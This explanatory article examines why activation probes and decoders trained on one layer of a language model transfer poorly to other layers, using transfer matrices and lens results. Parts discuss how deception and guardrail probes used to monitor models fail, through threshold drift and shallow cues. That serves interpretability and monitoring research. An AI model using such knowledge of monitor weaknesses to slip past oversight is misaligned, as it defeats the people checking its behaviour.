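# Why activation probes and decoders often fail to transfer between layers of the same model

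## What are probes and activation decoders, and what does transfer between layers mean?

Activation probes and activation decoders are tools for reading the internal state of a neural network. A language model turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into a vector of numbers, changes that vector through a series of layers, and uses the result to predict the next token. The vector at any layer is called an activation. A probe is a small classifier trained on activations to detect, for example, whether the model represents a statement as false or a request as dangerous. A decoder is a larger system trained to put the content of activations into words. Both tools learn from the activations of particular layers, and they often work worse on other layers of the same model, or sometimes not at all.

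### The residual stream

That loss is a little surprising, given how the layers connect. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer computes an update from the vector it receives and adds the update to that vector:

h(l+1) = h(l) + F(h(l))

Here h(l) is the activation that enters layer l, and F is that layer's function. F also depends on the vectors of other tokens, which the formula omits. The running sum is called the residual stream. The Bau Lab, a research group, traces this idea to Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021).

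Two features of this design suggest that one readout might work at every layer. First, the vector has the same width throughout the model. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token at each of them, so a tool that accepts activations from layer 10 also accepts them from layer 25. Second, each layer can only add to the vector, so what layer 5 wrote is still part of the sum at layer 20 unless a layer in between wrote something that cancels it. Later layers rely on this. *Talking Heads*, a study of communication between layers in two language models, found that earlier layers write features into small subspaces of the stream, from which later layers read them.

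Equal width alone is weak evidence that two sets of activations share coordinates, though. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) points out that layers read from and write to the stream through linear maps. One could therefore rotate the whole stream, adjust every matrix to match, and get a model that computes the same function with different coordinates, so a direction has a meaning only within one model. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) tests this directly on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, which have the same width and number of layers. On trivia tasks, probes moved from one model to the other averaged 48.0, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, while probes used on their own model averaged 96.6.

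The layers of a single model all read from and add to the same residual stream, but this doesn't guarantee that a readout trained on one layer will work on another. The main reason, given in the short technical note *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, is that each update depends nonlinearly on everything before it. The final layer is therefore not a linear function of a middle layer, and whether a readout transfers between them has to be tested.

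### Linear probes

A linear probe is the simplest readout. It computes

score = w·h + b

where w is a vector with one weight for each coordinate of the activation and b is a constant. For a yes-or-no property, a score above zero counts as yes.

To train a probe, a researcher runs the model on labelled texts and saves the activations at one layer. Each text has many tokens, so the researcher must also pick one token or combine several. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) uses the average over the last eight tokens of the prompt. An optimiser then finds the w and b that best predict the labels, usually by logistic regression, while the language model stays unchanged. For a property that comes in degrees, researchers can use ridge regression, which predicts a number and penalises large weights. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) used it in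 *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* to predict how strongly a model prefers each of a set of tasks. They fitted the weights on 4,000 tasks, chose the strength of the penalty on 1,000 others and tested the probe on a further 1,000.

Many probes also standardise the activations first, by subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. These means and standard deviations come from the training layer and are part of the probe, so recomputing them on the test layer adapts the probe slightly and should be reported.

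The formula shows what transfer requires. Apply the probe one layer later, without changing it, and the score becomes

w·h(l+1) + b = [w·h(l) + b] + w·F(h(l))

The new score is the old score plus what the layer added along w. If the layer added nothing in that direction, the probe gives the same answers as before. After ten layers, there are ten such terms. For the probe to transfer, their sum must be small, roughly equal for all inputs, or happen to correlate positively with the property. This gives some reason to expect better transfer between neighbouring layers than between layers half the model apart.

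Probing every layer goes back to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which trained a separate probe at each layer of an image classifier to predict the image's label. In the network ResNet-50, the probes' error fell almost continuously, from 0.94 after the first block to 0.31 after the last. Because each probe was trained and tested at its own layer, these results show how easy the label is to read at each depth, but not whether any single probe would work at two depths. A probe also couldn't be applied unchanged throughout ResNet-50, because it takes a fixed number of inputs and the number of channels grows at three places, from 256 to 2,048.

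### Decoders

A probe answers one question, which the researcher fixed before training. A decoder has open-ended output. Four kinds come up repeatedly in the research on layers:

- A vocabulary lens passes an activation through the model's own output matrix, in some versions after a learned correction such as that of Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, and returns a probability for every token in the vocabulary.
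- A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, in the hope that each direction stands for a recognisable concept.
- An activation verbalizer is a language model that turns an activation into a text description; Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train it together with a second model that has to rebuild the activation from the description.
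- An activation oracle, in the sense of Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, is a language model that answers questions about activations inserted into its input, for example whether the text behind them was a positive review.

### Three meanings of "does not transfer"

"Transfer between layers" can refer to three different claims, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others. The numbers in the examples below are invented.

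The weakest claim about transfer failure is that a probe or decoder trained at one layer fails at another if its weights are kept fixed. Suppose a probe trained at layer 10 distinguishes French text from English with 98% accuracy. At layer 25, the same probe is right 54% of the time, little better than chance. A new probe trained at layer 25 gets 98% again, so the language can still be identified there just as accurately, but with different weights.

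A stronger claim is that a readout refitted to the new layer also fails. Suppose a probe at layer 2 detects with 99% accuracy whether the last word of the prompt began with a capital letter. At layer 30, both the old probe and a new one trained on that layer perform at chance. Either the model has dropped the property by then, or it holds the property in a form that a linear probe cannot find with this much data. We can't tell which from this experiment, so it doesn't show that the information is gone.

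The last claim is about the conclusion drawn from a readout, and it can be true even when every readout works well. Suppose a researcher applies a vocabulary lens at layer 8 to an arithmetic question, sees no trace of the right answer, and concludes that the model does not know it. At layer 24, a lens fitted to that layer ranks the right answer first. Both lenses may be accurate for their own layers, but the researcher was wrong to draw a conclusion about the whole model from one layer.

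The first two claims differ in whether the probe is refitted, so a frozen probe's score is hard to interpret without a refitted probe's score for comparison. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* compares the two across related models, using a probe trained directly on the target model, with the same prompts and layer, as the ceiling for a probe transferred unchanged. The same design works between layers.

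Neuroscientists reason in the same way about brain recordings at different moments. *The Human Brain Encodes a Chronicle of Visual Events at Each Instant* infers that different populations of neurons were active if two decoders each work at their own moment but fail at the other's. According to *The representational dynamics of task and object processing in humans*, a failure to generalise indicates a different format only if the noise is stable. A language model has almost no measurement noise, but everything else a layer represents acts as noise for a probe for one property, and there is no reason to expect that background to stay the same from layer to layer.

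### Accuracy, AUROC and Pearson r

How bad a transfer looks depends partly on the metric. Accuracy is the share of examples on the correct side of the threshold. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some papers multiply it by 100. Pearson r measures how closely predicted and true values follow a straight line. It ranges from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relation.

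A probe might score two positive examples 2 and 1, and two negative examples −1 and −2. With a threshold of 0, accuracy is 100% and AUROC is 1. If every score is 3 higher at another layer, the scores become 5, 4, 2 and 1. All four examples now count as positive, so accuracy falls to 50%. AUROC is still 1 because both positives still rank above both negatives.

Adding the same number to every score, or multiplying every score by the same positive number, does not change AUROC or Pearson r. Any other change that preserves the order of the scores also leaves AUROC the same. Accuracy with a threshold of zero stays the same under the same multiplication but can drop sharply under a shift. Scaling the activations is different from scaling the scores, because it leaves the constant b unchanged. If the activations at the test layer are three times as long, the score becomes 3(w·h) + b, so the threshold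 is now in the wrong place and accuracy can fall.

King and Dehaene (2014), in *Characterizing the dynamics of mental representations*, prefer the area under the ROC curve (AUROC) because a classifier applied outside its training conditions may put every example in one category. That choice seems right for testing whether a direction keeps its meaning at another layer. But AUROC can badly mislead someone who runs a monitor with a fixed alarm threshold, since the alarm could go off for every input, or for none, even when the AUROC is 1.

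### Reading a transfer matrix

King and Dehaene's method was to train a classifier at each moment of a brain recording and test it at every other moment. With layers in place of moments, the result is a transfer matrix. Here is an invented one for a 30-layer model, with AUROC in each cell:

| Training layer | Test layer 5 | Test layer 15 | Test layer 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
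| 15 | 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 25 | 0.58 | 0.93 | 0.96 |

Each row shows one frozen probe's scores across layers, and each column shows different probes' scores on the same activations. The diagonal cells show how probes score on the layers they were trained on. The drop in score from using a frozen probe instead of refitting one is therefore the difference between its cell and the diagonal cell in the same column. At layer 25, the probe from layer 5 scores 0.52 and a refitted probe scores 0.96, so the older probe misses a property that is easy to decode at that layer.

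Comparing scores along a row of the matrix can mislead, because some layers are harder to probe than others. The probe trained on layer 15 scores 0.95 there and 0.74 on layer 5, a fall of 0.21. But layer 5's own probe scores only 0.80, so just 0.06 of the fall comes from using the wrong probe, and the other 0.15 reflects the harder layer. The same issue affects published matrices. Belrose and colleagues subtract a lens's loss on its own training layer from each cell, so their penalties combine the misfit of the lens with the difference in difficulty between the two layers.

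Layers 15 and 25 form a square block because a probe trained at either layer works at both. King and Dehaene interpret such a block as a sign of a stable code, and a narrow band along the diagonal as a sign of a code that keeps changing. Cells clearly below chance suggest that the pattern has returned with its sign reversed. Every cell has to be tested on new prompts. Each prompt produces an activation at every layer, so a prompt from the training set is not a fair test at any layer.

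A transfer matrix is also different from a table of similarities between weight vectors, as Gilg and colleagues note: two probes can point in different directions and still make the same predictions. For probes w and v on activations with covariance matrix Σ, the correlation between their scores is

wᵀΣv / √(wᵀΣw · vᵀΣv)

which equals the cosine of the angle between w and v if the activations vary equally in all directions. If most of the variation lies along one direction that both probes weight, their scores can agree closely even when w and v are almost at right angles.

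The invented matrix is also asymmetric. The probe from layer 15 loses 0.06 at layer 5, while the probe from layer 5 loses 0.33 at layer 15. This does not establish that layer 15 has a richer code that includes layer 5's, because a difference in noise can also produce an asymmetry. *Generalization asymmetry in multivariate cross-classification* (van den Hurk and Op de Beeck, 2019) reports simulations of pairs of datasets with an identical underlying pattern and different amounts of noise. Training on the noisier data and testing on the cleaner data worked better than the reverse, by more than 10% when the signal-to-noise ratios were about 0.05 and above 0.4. In King and Dehaene's simulations, going from clean to noisy worked better, so it is hard to predict which direction noise will favour. It is better to look for a concrete difference between the activations of the two layers. Belrose and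 colleagues found one in the language model Pythia 12B, where lenses transferred worse from layers with a few coordinates of extreme variance to layers without them than in the other direction.

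## How well do linear probes work at layers they were not trained on?

A frozen linear probe usually works well at layers near the one it was trained on, and sometimes across about half of the model. The large losses occur when a probe trained on an early layer is applied to a late one, or the reverse. In those cases it may do little better than guessing, and a few probes have done clearly worse than guessing.

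### Task preference in Gemma-3-27B-IT

Gilg and colleagues computed a transfer matrix for probes that predict how strongly Gemma-3-27B-IT prefers some tasks to others. They gave the model two tasks at a time, recorded which one it completed, and fitted each task with a utility, a number that is higher the more readily the model chooses that task. They trained ridge probes to predict these utilities at 20 layers, from layer 2 to layer 59 of 62. They did this at two tokens, the end-of-turn token that closes the user's message and the role marker soon after it that names the assistant as the next speaker.

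On the diagonal of the matrix, Pearson r is about 0.6 at layer 2, rises smoothly to a plateau between layers 26 and 35, and then declines slowly. It peaks at 0.835 at layer 29 for the role marker and at 0.825 at layer 32 for the end-of-turn token.

The curve is smooth, but the probes' direction changes between the early and late layers. Gilg and colleagues compared the weight vectors of the 20 probes and found two blocks. Probes from layers 29 to 59 all point in broadly the same direction, with a cosine of at least 0.5 between any two and at least 0.8 between neighbours. Probes from layers 2 to 17 form a looser block and are close to orthogonal to the late-layer probes. A cosine of 0.5 is high here because each activation has 5,376 numbers, and two random directions in that many dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√5376, or 0.014.

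Transfer follows the same blocks. From about layer 26 onward, a probe from any layer predicts preferences at any other layer almost as well as the diagonal scores. Between the early and late halves of the model, transfer falls off in both directions, though the paper's text doesn't put a number on the drop. Gilg and colleagues conclude that the preference vector is a single axis that stays stable across most of the network. That's fair for the last 58% of the layers, but the early probes don't share the axis. (Steering, which here means adding the probe's direction to the activations to change the model's choices, works best at layer 23, before the stable block begins.)

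The late probes agree more closely than their cosines suggest. Suppose a layer's own probe reaches r = 0.8. A frozen probe with a cosine of 0.5 to it would reach only about 0.4 if activations varied equally in all directions and the rest of the frozen probe's score were unrelated to preference. But the measured values stay near the diagonal, so the activations must vary mostly in ways that affect both probes alike.

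Probes with low cosine similarity can also transfer within a single layer. Gilg and colleagues trained separate probes at layer 32 for seven personas: the model's default assistant, with no persona prompt, and six prompted characters, one of them evil. The average cosine between these probes was 0.09 and the highest was 0.31. Even so, every probe predicted every other persona's preferences better than expected from the overlap between the two personas' tastes. A low cosine between an early and a late probe is therefore weak evidence that the layers use different codes, whereas the transfer scores directly establish the failure to transfer.

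### What the failure between blocks rules out

Probes refitted on either side of the boundary can predict preference, with r of about 0.6 at layer 2 and above 0.8 at layer 32, so missing information can't explain the failure. This is the weakest kind of transfer failure described in the previous section.

However, the early and late probes may predict preference from different cues. If a model likes maths and dislikes writing marketing copy, one can guess its preferences fairly well from the topic alone. Gilg and colleagues tested how much this matters at layer 32 by removing the probe's direction from the activations, training a new probe on what was left, and repeating this several times. On tasks from familiar topics, r barely changed, but on topics left out of training it collapsed after the first removal. So even a single layer contains several directions that predict preference, and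 most of them depend on topic.

A layer-2 probe may well rely on directions like these. If so, probes would fail to transfer between blocks partly because they rely on different cues, rather than because the same cue is encoded differently. Testing the early probes on held-out topics would help separate the two explanations.

A misplaced threshold or uniform growth in the activations can't explain the failure either, because neither affects Pearson r. Uneven growth might explain it, because if a few coordinates grow much faster than the rest, they change the weighted sum, and r can fall.

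A probe can also fail because its threshold is wrong, even though it still ranks examples well. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) reports this for safety probes that were kept frozen at the same layer while the model was updated. For a probe with one hidden layer, the false-positive rate drifted by a factor of two or more in seven of nine tests, while AUROC changed by at most 0.0079 in any of the nine. Resetting the threshold brought the false-positive rate back to within a factor of two of its target in every test. This would not fix a preference probe trained on an early layer and applied to a late one, because that probe ranks the tasks incorrectly.

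### Word order in Greek

A second matrix shows good transfer in the middle of a model and a break much later. In *Late Transformer Layers Recode Syntax Canonically*, Zacharopoulos, Tsoukala and colleagues (2026) studied Greek relative clauses, in which the subject can come before the verb (the usual, or canonical, order) or after it without changing the meaning. They ran 128 sentences containing these clauses through Llama-Krikri-8B-Base, a Greek-English model with 32 layers, and trained logistic regressions to tell the two orders apart.

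Probes trained at roughly layers 5 to 19 worked above chance at a wide range of other layers. Towards the end of the model, AUROC approached 0.5 even for probes tested at their own layer. Zacharopoulos and colleagues then trained a single probe on layers 20 to 31 and tested it on each of layers 0 to 19. Its AUROC was significantly below 0.5 at several consecutive early layers, so it tended to rank the two orders the wrong way round there. The weights of the single-layer probes also changed sign around layer 22. The same pattern appeared in two related models and in a larger set of 1,024 sentences.

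The paper relies most on another result, that the late probe labelled 99.3% of the non-canonical sentences as canonical at those early layers. This is weaker evidence of a reversed code than it looks, because the probe also labelled 98.0% of the canonical sentences as canonical, so it was giving nearly every sentence the same label. A shifted threshold could produce the 99.3% figure even if the probe ranked the sentences perfectly. The case for a reversal therefore depends on the AUROC below 0.5 and the change of sign.

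Both findings also come from an unusual kind of probe. Zacharopoulos and colleagues gave the classifier only four statistics (mean, variance, skewness and kurtosis) summarising each sentence's activations. Their matrix therefore shows how well probes on these statistics transfer between layers. A probe on the full activation could use thousands of directions that the statistics discard, and might transfer better or worse.

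### Right and wrong answers

Yuan and Vlachos (2026) report the most severe failure in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, although their numbers are hard to interpret. They gave models pairs of statements, such as "Alice is married to Bob" and "Alice is married to Alice", and asked whether the first entails or contradicts the second. They trained linear probes on the first 20% of layers to predict whether the model would answer correctly, then applied the probes unchanged to the last 40%.

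In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the probes' error rose from 0.75% at the early layers to 86.1% at the late ones. It rose from 3.2% to 86.3% in Gemma-4-E4B-It, and from 33.7% to 58.5% in Qwen-3.5-9B-Instruct. When the error on a yes-or-no question is 86%, reversing every prediction would make 86% of them right. The late layers may therefore still carry the information, with the early probe getting its sign wrong.

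Yuan and Vlachos suggest that failed contradiction cases drift towards the entailment cases in late layers, so the probe mistakes one for the other. That can't fully explain the probe's 86% error. About 30% of items were contradictions in the version of the benchmark they used for the Llama model. If the probe's test data had a similar split, mislabelling every contradiction would produce an error of only about 30%, and the probe would also have to get most of the entailment items wrong to reach 86%.

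It's also unclear what the probes detected. The Llama model answered "entailment" almost every time, so nearly all its right answers were on entailment items and nearly all its wrong ones were on contradictions. A probe could score well just by telling the two types of question apart. For a fourth model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen3-8B, the paper lists an error of 97.3% at the early layers, where the probe was trained. A properly fitted two-class probe shouldn't do worse than guessing on its own layers, so the labels or the scoring may be wrong. These results are a reason to check other matrices for reversed predictions, but they don't show how common reversals are.

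### A case where transfer is good

Transfer is much better in a looped language model, which passes its activations through the same stack of layers several times before it answers. Each pass adds depth to the computation but reuses the same weights. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports results from a four-loop model for probes that rank candidate answers by how likely they are to be correct.

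At loop 4, probes trained at loop 2 or 3 matched the accuracy of probes trained there to within 0.02, and their scores had a rank correlation of 0.90 to 0.99 with those of the loop-4 probes. Moving probes among loops 2, 3 and 4 caused no measurable loss in either direction. But probes trained at loop 1 lost 0.11 to 0.21 in accuracy at loop 4, and their scores had a rank correlation of only 0.53 to 0.78 with those of the loop-4 probes.

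In the reverse test, a loop-4 probe applied at loop 1 did about as well as loop 1's own probe, which suggests that the two loops use the same code despite that loss. The loop-4 probe scored 0.021 lower at layer 16 and 0.009 higher at layer 24, both within the margin of error. If the loop-4 direction had no meaning at loop 1, the probe would have fallen to chance, 0.12 to 0.15 lower.

The paper suggests that all four loops largely share one direction. The loop-1 probe may also have learned patterns that exist only in loop 1 and mislead it in later loops. Noise is another plausible cause. Accuracy at loop 1 was only 0.40 to 0.43, against about 0.6 at loop 3 in the same model, and a probe trained on a weak signal learns less precise weights. King and Dehaene's simulations of noise produced the same asymmetry. The paper also lists changes in scale between loops and short probe training (60 optimiser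 steps) as possible causes.

This example suggests that a study can overstate how much a property's encoding changes between layers if it tests transfer in only one direction. A probe trained at an early layer may fail at a late layer even when a probe trained at the late layer works well at the early one.

### Equal scores at two layers can hide different features

Many papers train a new probe at every layer and report only how well each one works on its own layer. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026), for example, probes for deception in four Gemma 3 models passed an AUROC of 0.98 within the first 15–20% of layers and stayed above 0.996 from 30% of depth to the last layer. One of the four is the 27-billion-parameter model that Gilg and colleagues used, and the preference probes in that model show why high scores at every layer don't imply that one probe would work for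 all of them. The deception paper also cautions that its early probes may be detecting differences in the system prompt, and it excludes the first 30% of layers when choosing the best one.

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) gives an example of probes at different layers that score equally well but rely on different features. Probes trained to separate true simple factual statements from false ones were nearly perfect from layer 4 onward. But on negated versions of those statements, probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC close to 0, meaning they ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones. Probes trained the same way on the middle layers also worked on negated statements.

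The early probes had probably learned something like whether the subject and the description belong together, which gives the wrong answer when the statement contains "not". If a transfer matrix is built only from affirmative statements, an early probe might transfer well to a middle layer, and a researcher would wrongly conclude that both layers represent truth in the same way. Test sets for transfer should include examples where the likely cues predict different labels.

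### Where the boundaries fall

Expressed as a share of the model's depth, the breaks fall in different places:

| Property and model | Where transfer is good | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Task preference, Gemma-3-27B-IT | Layers 26–59 of 62 (42–95%) | Between layers 17 and 26 (27–42%) |
| Greek word order, Llama-Krikri-8B-Base | Layers 5–19 of 32 (about 16–60%) | Around layers 20–22 (about 63–70%) |
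| Right or wrong answer, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Not tested layer by layer | Somewhere between the first 20% and the last 40% |
| Correct candidate, looped model | Loops 2–4 | From loop 1 to loop 4, in that direction only |

Two-thirds of the way through the model, the preference probes are in the middle of their stable block, while the word-order probes are changing sign. So a researcher can't assume that the boundary for one property applies to another. It's hard to say why the boundaries differ, because the studies differ in model, property, tokens and type of probe all at once. Measuring transfer between layers for several properties in one model, on the same tokens, would show how much depends on the property.

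Indirect evidence also suggests that probes from early layers transfer poorly. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports how well probes for five safety concepts transferred from Qwen-7B to two other models through a learned alignment between the models. The alignment can correct for a change of coordinates, which makes this test easier than frozen transfer in one respect. Probes from 25% of the way through Qwen-7B still reached an AUROC of only 0.59 to 0.63 at every layer tested in Mistral-7B. Probes from the halfway point reached 0.85 to 0.88, and those from the last layer reached 0.91 to 0.93.

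On the larger model Qwen-2.5-14B, the early probes scored 0.82 to 0.87 at the first three layers tested but only 0.63 at the last, where probes from Qwen-7B's last layer scored 0.92. This fits a break between early and late layers, although the early probes may also be weaker to begin with.

The boundaries need not be sharp. Nordby, Pais and Parrack (2026) found that deception directions rotate gradually across layers in 12 models with 0.5 billion to 176 billion parameters. Gradual rotation can still leave a stable block, as it does in the preference probes. Gilg and colleagues sampled about every third layer, so the late block from layer 29 to layer 59 spans roughly ten steps. If the probes on either side of each step had a cosine of 0.8, and each step turned in an unrelated direction, the probes at the two ends of the block would have a cosine of about 0.8¹⁰, or 0.11. The observed minimum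 is 0.5. Either the probes typically rotate less at each step, with a cosine of about 0.93, or they keep a common component while the rest of their weights change.

### Do non-linear probes transfer better?

A linear probe uses a single direction, so a more flexible probe might seem likely to survive a change of layers better. The usual candidate is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network that computes

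score = v·ReLU(Wh + c) + d

where the matrix W holds several directions instead of one, c and d are constants, v weights the results, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, found that MLP probes transferred to other layers better than linear ones, and that accuracy declined smoothly with distance for both.

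Other results show no such advantage. In Yuan and Vlachos's test on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, an MLP had an error of 83.4% at the late layers, against 86.1% for the linear probe. This comparison has the same problems as the linear result. The appendix also describes the MLP as trained on late-layer activations, which is difficult to reconcile with an error so far above 50%. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* provides a cleaner comparison, although it tests probes across model versions instead of layers. The drift in the MLP's false-positive rate was within a factor of 1.5 of the linear probe's in all nine tests.

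There is no general reason to expect an MLP to do better than a linear probe at other layers, because it is trained to fit only the training layer. Scaling every activation by the same positive factor can also change how an MLP ranks examples, but it doesn't change a linear probe's ranking. Suppose an MLP computes ReLU(a) − 2·ReLU(a − 1.5), where a is the activation's component along some direction. An example with a = 1 scores 1, and an example with a = 0.5 scores 0.5. At another layer, where every activation is three times as long, the same examples have a = 3 and a = 1.5, so they score 0 and 1.5, and their order reverses. A linear probe along the same direction would still rank them correctly, and its AUROC wouldn't change.

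MLP probes may still transfer better for some properties, for instance if several of their directions remain useful when one stops working. To test this, researchers would have to compare each frozen probe with a probe of the same type refitted at the new layer. Accuracy alone is not enough, because an MLP probe that scores higher at every layer, including the one it was trained on, will reach a given accuracy at more layers than a linear probe even if both lose the same amount in transfer.

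## How well do vocabulary lenses and sparse autoencoders carry over between layers?

Decoders transfer between layers much as linear probes do. A vocabulary lens fitted to one layer usually works at nearby layers with a small loss. Sparse autoencoders also do best on the layer they were trained on, and for a given token, a feature is often active at only one or a few layers. The oldest vocabulary lens, the logit lens, has to transfer further because it applies the model's last step to every earlier layer. On some models it gives nothing useful until late in the network.

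### The logit lens

The logit lens is the simplest case of frozen transfer, since it involves no training. A language model turns its final activation into a prediction in two steps. It normalises the vector, then multiplies it by an output matrix called the unembedding, which gives a score (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens does the same to an activation from the middle of the model:

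LogitLens(h(l)) = LayerNorm(h(l))·W_U

Here W_U is the unembedding. In a transfer matrix, this would be the row for a readout trained on the last layer.

The final activation is h(l) plus everything the remaining layers add. As Belrose and colleagues point out, the lens amounts to setting those later updates to zero. The result is often described as the model's prediction if it stopped at layer l, which is fair only if the activation at layer l is already in the form the unembedding takes as input.

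The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020 on GPT-2, where the predictions moved fairly steadily towards the final answer from layer to layer. The lens did much worse on GPT-Neo, a later family of open models. In an example from GPT-Neo-2.7B, it gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21. nostalgebraist tried including the model's last layer in the lens, but this only partly solved the problem.

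In more than half of the layers of two other models, BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's top token was often the input token rather than a plausible next token. This output is still informative, because the residual stream starts out as an encoding of the current token. But the lens therefore shows different kinds of information at different layers, and a user can't tell which kind from the output alone.

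The lens is also biased towards some tokens, whatever the text. Belrose and colleagues averaged the lens's probabilities over a dataset and compared them with the model's average final probabilities, using KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. The divergence was 4 to 5 bits at most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B. It was only 0.0068 bits between the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, even though those models differ greatly in size. This bias resembles the misplaced threshold of a frozen probe, except that every token in the vocabulary has its own offset.

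### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues' tuned lens adds two corrections. The later layers' updates don't average to zero, so replacing them with zero shifts the activation away from what the unembedding normally receives. Adding a constant vector b fixes the average. The directions in which activations vary also change with depth, and multiplying by a matrix A can correct for that:

TunedLens(h(l)) = LogitLens(A(l)·h(l) + b(l))

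Each layer has its own translator, made up of A and b, and all layers share the same unembedding. Belrose and colleagues also tried learning a new unembedding for each layer, but this took considerably more training and often gave worse predictions.

They trained each translator to minimise the KL divergence between the lens's output and the model's final output. The target is therefore the model's prediction, whether or not it's correct. Every translator starts as the identity, which leaves the activation unchanged, and a penalty on the weights pulls it towards the identity during training. Training took 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, or 66 million tokens in total.

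The tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens in every model family tested, meaning it gave higher probability to the tokens that came next, and it was much less biased. The logit lens gives the frozen score at each layer and the tuned lens gives something close to a refitted score, so the gap between them comes mostly from using the wrong readout. When the logit lens fails on GPT-Neo or BLOOM, much of the information about the next token is already in the activation, and an affine map is enough to extract it.

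### Transfer penalties in Pythia 12B

Having trained one lens per layer, Belrose and colleagues could test each lens on all the other layers. They did this on Pythia 12B and defined the transfer penalty as

penalty(l → m) = loss of lens l at layer m − loss of lens l at layer l

where the loss is the cross-entropy, which is the logarithm of perplexity. Penalties were low overall and lowest between nearby layers.

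This is good evidence against the claim that readouts never transfer. A lens has to give a sensible probability to every token in a vocabulary of about 50,000, so it can fail in many more ways than a probe that gives a yes-or-no answer. Cross-entropy also penalises errors of scale and offset that don't affect AUROC.

However, an ordinary probe may not transfer as far as a lens does in the same model. The lenses all share one unembedding and one target, and the weight penalty pulls their translators towards the identity, and so towards each other. Two probes trained separately on different layers to detect, say, deception have nothing similar to keep them aligned.

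Belrose and colleagues then looked for a property of the layers that would predict the penalties. They computed the covariance matrix of the activations at each layer, which records how much each coordinate varies and which coordinates vary together. They compared the matrices C and D of two layers with

⟨C, D⟩ / (‖C‖·‖D‖)

which is the cosine similarity one gets by writing out each matrix as a long list of numbers. It doesn't change if all the activations at one layer are longer.

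In Pythia 12B, layer 4 introduces two outlier dimensions that dominate the covariance, so layers before and after that point have very different covariances. With those two dimensions removed, the covariances become gradually less similar as the distance between layers grows. The transfer penalty was generally lower between layers with more similar covariances (Spearman correlation of −0.78).

The correlation between covariance similarity and transfer penalty is useful for prediction, but it's weaker evidence about what causes the penalty. Similarity falls and penalties rise as layers get farther apart, so the two would correlate even if covariance had no effect on transfer. Comparing pairs of layers that are equally far apart would be a better test. Two layers can also have identical covariances and still encode a property differently, for instance if two coordinates with the same variance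 swap roles.

Penalties were higher when lenses trained on layer 5 or later were used on earlier layers than in the other direction, perhaps because the later lenses relied on the outlier dimensions. But earlier layers are harder to decode, and the penalty includes that difference, so it would be higher in this direction even without outliers.

Suppose the best lens for layer 3 has a loss of 5.0, the best lens for layer 10 has a loss of 4.0, and using the other layer's lens adds exactly 0.3 to the loss at either layer. The layer 10 lens then has a loss of 5.3 at layer 3, a penalty of 1.3 relative to its loss at layer 10. The layer 3 lens has a loss of 4.3 at layer 10, a penalty of −0.7 relative to its loss at layer 3. The misfit is the same in both directions, so the whole asymmetry comes from the difference in difficulty between the layers. Subtracting the loss of the test layer's own lens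 instead would remove this effect and show how much of the asymmetry in Pythia 12B could be due to the outliers.

### Visual tokens

Those results come from text. *LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) later found that per-layer translators help much less with images. The paper studied vision-language models, in which an image encoder turns each patch of an image into a vector and a small network, the connector, maps that vector into the input space of a language model. The language model then processes the patches as if they were words. In the main experiments, only the connector was trained.

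Krojer and colleagues asked whether a lens's top five words had anything to do with the patch or the rest of the image. GPT-5 judged this, and it agreed with human annotators in 84.4% of 1,020 cases. They trained tuned lenses for four combinations of language model and image encoder. The table gives the share of patches that GPT-5 judged interpretable, averaged over layers:

| Lens | OLMo-7B with CLIP | Qwen2-7B with SigLIP | LLaMA3-8B with DINOv2 | LLaMA3-8B with SigLIP |
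|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | 34.3% | 10.8% | 7.2% | 7.1% |
| Tuned lens | 25.2% | 7.4% | 6.4% | 8.9% |
| LatentLens | 72.3% | 74.3% | 77.4% | 62.3% |

The tuned lens was slightly better than the logit lens in one case and worse in the other three. In OLMo, it helped at early layers, but at layers 24 to 31 the share of interpretable patches fell by 31 to 44 percentage points.

This is consistent with the results on text because the goal is different. A tuned lens is trained to reproduce the model's final prediction, which at an image patch is a prediction of the next token and needn't name anything in the patch. For a patch showing the word "couch", for example, the logit lens returned "potato", a plausible next word. Improving a translator's match to the final output can therefore make its descriptions of the image less accurate.

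Too little training data may also have contributed. Krojer and colleagues used about 1.15 million visual tokens, less than 2% of what Belrose and colleagues used, and a translator for a model with 4,096 numbers per token has almost 17 million weights. They started each translator from the identity and penalised its weights, but the large drop at late layers, where a translator has little to correct, suggests this wasn't enough.

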